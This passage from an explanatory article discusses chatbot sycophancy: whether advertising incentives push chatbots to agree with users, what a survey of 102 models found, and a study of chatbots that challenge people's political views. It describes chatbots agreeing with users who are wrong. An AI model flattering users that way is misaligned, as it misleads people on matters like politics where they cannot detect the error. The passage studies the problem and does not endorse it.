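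The argument from accuracy is convincing for code and tax bills, where users can discover a mistake, but much weaker for politics and quarrels, where they may never learn that a chatbot was wrong to agree with them. The available measurements don't yet show the predicted slide toward flattery, though. The survey of 102 models, which looked only at first replies, found no significant trend in sycophancy since 2024, even though it covered models in use seven months after ChatGPT's ads began.

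Companies could also build chatbots that disagree without driving people away. *Designed to Agree* describes a study in which Hruschka and Appel had 1,035 Americans discuss their most deeply held political positions with chatbots that challenged them. One chatbot was blunt. Another acknowledged the person's view and hedged its own claims, and the third did the same but also paraphrased what the person said and asked questions. People who talked to the third became less extreme, felt warmer toward those who disagreed with them and were more willing to talk to such people afterward. However, the participants were assigned to these chatbots, and a company would need to know whether people would choose one that argued with them over a more agreeable one.
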